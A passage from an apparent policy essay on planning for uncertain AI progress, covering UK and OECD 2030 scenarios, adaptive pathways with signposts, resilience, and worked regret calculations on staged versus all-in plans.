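One example is the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). For its original scenarios in 2023, the office worked with more than 70 experts to pick five factors that were both important and highly uncertain. Each factor had two extreme outcomes, which gave 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 edition has six factors: AI capability, access to AI, security, adoption,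 job displacement and international cooperation. It again presents five scenarios:

| Scenario | AI progress by 2030 | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited adoption; security measures contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Many companies and countries compete; misuse is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | Many new jobs, shared safety standards and an economic boom |
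| Transformation Economy | Continues | People lose jobs on a large scale while profits mostly go abroad |
| Take-Off | Accelerates rapidly | Misaligned AI poses severe risks; developers neglect safety as they race |

The advantage of using several axes is clearest in the two slow scenarios. Both get the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but Slow Burn gets 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A minister who knew that progress would slow still wouldn't know whether to expect manageable cybercrime or serious harm from widely available AI. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also reach the same level of capability as each other, but with very different effects on jobs.

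The scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so officials can add a policy to each one and work out what would change. The Government Office for Science reports that departments have widely used the earlier set this way. This shows there is demand for scenarios, but not that they led to better policies.

Other bodies have chosen fewer axes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) describes four futures for work based on AI progress and workforce readiness. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four futures by the pace of AI progress, which stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It finds too little evidence to rule out any of them and gives no probabilities. It also scores AI separately on nine kinds of ability and adds variants such as "Digital-Only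 AI" and "Forgetful AI", so readers can see that progress might be uneven. The paper contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*.

Scenarios about AI go out of date quickly. The British office developed its first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it in June 2026. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025. In their scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours. In software, at least, the best models seem to have passed that level within a year.

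The axes may also be less independent than they look. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, though it acknowledges that access, law or public distrust could prevent this. Its one take-off scenario combines rapid progress with misaligned AI, poor security and an arms race. If a policy fails in that scenario, officials can't easily tell which of these caused the failure. A second take-off scenario, with good security and close cooperation between countries, would help them separate the causes.

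A government can't work out how much to spend from scenarios without probabilities. Suppose a £1 billion programme would help only in the Take-Off scenario. It might be a bargain if that scenario had a 20% chance of happening, and a waste if the chance were 0.1%. The five scenarios provide no basis for choosing between those figures.

### Adaptive pathways and signposts

Robust decision making can also help design plans that change over time. Popper and colleagues recommend policies with built-in mechanisms for responding to circumstances, such as a safety valve in climate policy that makes sure emissions fall without letting the cost get too high.

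An adaptive pathway extends this to a sequence of actions. Planners decide what to do now, which signposts to watch, what readings should trigger the next action, and how long that action takes to prepare. The result is a set of routes with agreed points for changing course. Anthropic's rule has a single trigger, whereas a pathway can have several, including triggers for relaxing a policy. For AI, part of one might look like this:

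| If this happens | Then do this |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators at two companies find progress 1.5 times as fast | Put evaluators in every leading company and strengthen security |
| Progress doubles with no increase in chips | Limit the compute that companies use for automated research |
| Nobody finds an acceleration for two years | Move money to retraining and wider access to AI |

*Pacing the Frontier* fits this approach, because the tools it requests would have to exist before any trigger could work. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) makes compatible proposals. It recommends that policymakers be able to act early and scale up their response, that regulation adjust quickly to changing conditions, and that risk thresholds account for AI's behaviour as a complex system.

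The earlier example puts a rough limit on what signposts are worth. If the three worlds are equally likely, the staged plan averages 55 points. A government that knew in advance which world it was in could choose the best plan for it and average about 67. Perfect signposts would therefore add about 12 points, and real ones less. The Government Office for Science says that more data can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. That seems too pessimistic for AI, because AI companies already have figures on research compute and staff that would narrow the range for r.

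Using more than one signpost reduces the chance of missing a take-off but increases false alarms. Suppose each of two independent signposts has a 20% chance of missing a real take-off and a 10% chance of a false alarm. A government that acts when either is triggered will miss only 4% of take-offs but will have a false alarm 19% of the time. If both signposts rely on data from the same company, they will tend to fail together, so the second adds less protection.

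Choosing the wrong measure is a more basic problem. According to *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on improvements in its pretraining perplexity and proposed using it as a measure for pacing AI development. Pretraining is the first major stage of training a language model, and perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies can measure perplexity precisely, but it wouldn't directly reflect improvements from later training or from letting a model work longer on each answer, which were behind much of the acceleration in 2024. Relying on it alone would be dangerous, though it could be useful alongside other measures.

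Pathways also work only if planners can recognise the last safe moment to act, and can do so early enough. A government can wait to add a flood barrier until the sea has risen by a set amount, because the sea rises slowly and anyone can measure it. In a hidden software explosion, the trigger might become visible only after it was too late for the next step to help. Planners can address this by doing the slow preparations in advance, but that leaves less to decide later and makes the plan more like a bet on a fast take-off.

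### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather help society withstand and recover from harm than try to forecast exactly which harm will come. Secure software, pandemic protection, AI incident reporting and a free press are useful whether AI progress is slow or fast. They distrust policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a failure or abuse at one of them would then affect everyone.

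*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 Breakthrough Journal essay by two writers on environmental policy, similarly rejects debates about a single probability of catastrophe and recommends examining the actual ways AI could lead to disaster. In the writers' experience, new risks usually resemble old ones more than people admit, and the useful remedies are less sweeping than either alarmists or their critics suppose. They claim no special expertise in AI, and their experience comes from technologies that couldn't improve themselves. Still, a government can work out what to block from a described pathway but not from a probability.

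The obvious objection to relying on resilience is that recovery takes time. Suppose a country needs three months to recover from a serious AI-enabled attack and suffers one a year. It then has nine months to learn from each attack before the next. If everything speeds up fivefold except recovery, attacks arrive every 2.4 months, and the country never finishes recovering from one before the next begins. Resilience also doesn't help after an event that nobody survives.

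Defenders of resilience can partly answer this objection by pointing out that a country can repair its software and stockpile protective equipment beforehand, and that AI can speed up defence as well as attack. Defences generally keep up in Slow Burn, one of the two slow British scenarios, but fall behind in Open Frontier, the other. Narayanan and Kapoor can also appeal to their view that AI takes decades to spread through the economy. But that is an assumption about speed, so anyone who adopts resilience as a complete strategy because of it is still relying on a variable.

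Some resilience measures could also make things worse in a fast take-off. Wide access to powerful AI reduces dependence on a few companies, but a government that later needs a pause would have to persuade or stop more developers. Secure software and incident reporting don't have this drawback, so they are easier to justify under every forecast.

### Objections to robust plans

A single catastrophic world can outweigh all the others, so how a plan performs in comfortable futures hardly matters to someone who expects misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone. Suppose the fast world is much more dangerous than the earlier table assumed, so that the bet on slow scores −1,000 there and the staged plan −200. The staged plan's largest regret rises to 260, and the bet on fast becomes the best choice under the minimax rule. If the other two worlds are equally likely, the staged plan has the best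 average only when the chance of a fast take-off is between about 1% and 10%.

This is a serious objection to any robust plan that leaves the catastrophe in place. But robust decision making is supposed to reveal such failures so that planners can fix them. Suppose the government adds an emergency brake to the staged plan, such as a tested way to shut down large training runs. The brake lowers the score by 10 points in each of the milder worlds but raises it from −200 to 40 in the fast world. The new scores are 40, 45 and 55, and the largest regret is 25, which is lower than for either bet. If a brake like this is feasible, the government can protect itself without being confident that a take-off is coming. If it isn't, the choice depends much more on how likely the fast world is.

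The worst case alone is a poor basis for planning, because people can imagine a catastrophe for almost any policy. Emergency powers over AI could help a government entrench itself, and a badly enforced pause could put the least careful developer in the lead. A planner who gives unlimited weight to misaligned AI but none to these outcomes has chosen which worst case to count.

Another objection is that robust plans can be mediocre everywhere. The staged plan in the original table isn't the best in any of the three worlds. Losing at most 15 points seems reasonable for the protection it gives, but some half-measures achieve far less than half of what the full measure would. A partial pause might just move the work to another company, and security that stops criminals might do nothing against a foreign state.

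Suppose the staged plan spreads its money so thinly that it scores 20, 40 and 50. Its largest regret is 40, so it still beats either bet under the minimax rule. But if the two milder worlds are equally likely, it never has the best average, whatever the probability of a fast take-off. At 40%, for instance, both bets average 42 points and the staged plan averages 35. Someone who disliked being badly wrong might choose it anyway, but most governments would do better to choose one of the bets.

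Defenders of robust planning can reply that this is a bad plan and that testing it against a range of probabilities reveals its weakness. They can also fully fund the few measures that work only at full strength and postpone others. That is good advice, but it means that keeping options open isn't a sufficient reason to choose a plan. Planners also have to show that the early steps accomplish something by themselves or make a later step possible.

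Critics can also object that the choice of scenarios brings back a single decisive variable. The OECD paper arranges its four futures by the pace of AI progress, and the British office sorts its five first by capability. Take-off is one of the scenarios in each set, so anyone who treats the scenarios as equally likely gives it a 25% chance in the OECD set or 20% in the British one, although neither body meant to assign it a probability. In the original worked example, 20% is only just enough to favour the staged plan over the bet on slow.

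Part of the reply is that planners can use a variable to test a plan without assuming a particular value for it. A plan that does acceptably whether r is 0.7 or 1.4 doesn't depend on which value is correct. Planners can also reduce the influence of hand-picked stories by having a computer generate thousands of combinations of values, or by publishing the scenarios they rejected and their reasons.

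Planners still have to judge which futures to include. If they leave out every future in which AI improves itself within weeks, they have in effect assumed that r is low or that the loop is slow, and their plan will look robust because they never tested it against those futures.
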